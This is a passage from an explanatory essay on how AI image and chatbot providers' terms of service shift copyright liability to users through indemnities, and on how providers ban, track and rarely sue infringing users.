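A contract binds only the people who agree to it. The plumber's owner never accepted Midjourney's terms and can sue Midjourney, the subscriber or both. If the owner wins $150,000 from Midjourney, the company may demand that sum from the subscriber under the indemnity, but the owner keeps the money either way. A subscriber on the $10 plan probably cannot pay it, so Midjourney would bear most of the loss. A clause that makes users responsible for outputs may support Midjourney's argument that the subscriber legally made the picture, but a court will decide that question under copyright law.

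A business customer with an indemnity from its AI provider likewise remains liable to the rights owner. If the provider goes bankrupt or claims that an exclusion applies, the customer may have to pay the owner first and try to recover the money from the provider later.

Several groups of users have no indemnity. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that such protection generally does not cover people using free versions, and the consumer terms above offer none to paying subscribers either. OpenAI excludes features it is still testing. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may have no company to indemnify them. These indemnities cover intellectual property claims, so they would not protect a business sued because its chatbot accused a dentist of theft.

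This leaves the people least able to judge the risk with the least protection. A large company can employ a lawyer to read the exclusions, while a person making birthday invitations may not know that someone owns the character in the picture. The user could ask a court to refuse to enforce a sweeping indemnity as unfair, and most of the clauses apply only as far as the law permits, but few people would want to pay to argue the case.

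### Bans, records and lawsuits against users

All these providers reserve the right to close accounts. OpenAI says it will terminate repeat infringers "where appropriate". Midjourney threatens infringers with legal action or a permanent ban. Open Terms Archive's *Midjourney strengthens policies on intellectual property infringements* notes that Midjourney's terms previously mentioned legal action only where infringement cost the company money.

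Terms of service set out what a company may do, but they don't show how often it does it. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) criticized how little had been done to stop people making illegal images with Grok, even though xAI had said it would suspend them. To enforce a ban, a company also needs a reliable way to recognize the banned person. Midjourney allows each user only one account. At OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second one. Requiring payment helps, because a card is harder to replace than an email address. X said its January restrictions would help ensure that people who abused Grok "can be held accountable", according to Newswav's *Elon Musk's X restricts Grok photo editing*.

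Whether anyone can trace a user later depends on the records the provider keeps. Midjourney reserves the right to give third parties a user's email address, usage history and IP addresses when it investigates a complaint. It also makes users' pictures public by default, which helps owners find copies of their work. SpaceXSI lets its staff review what users generate, but when a user deletes a conversation, it normally disappears within 30 days, perhaps before an owner has learned of the copy.

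Lawsuits against users appear to be rare. xAI first sued a user in July 2026, and the studios suing Midjourney have not sued its subscribers. A subscriber considering selling copied characters therefore faces harsh terms of service but, as far as the public record shows, little chance that anyone will enforce them.
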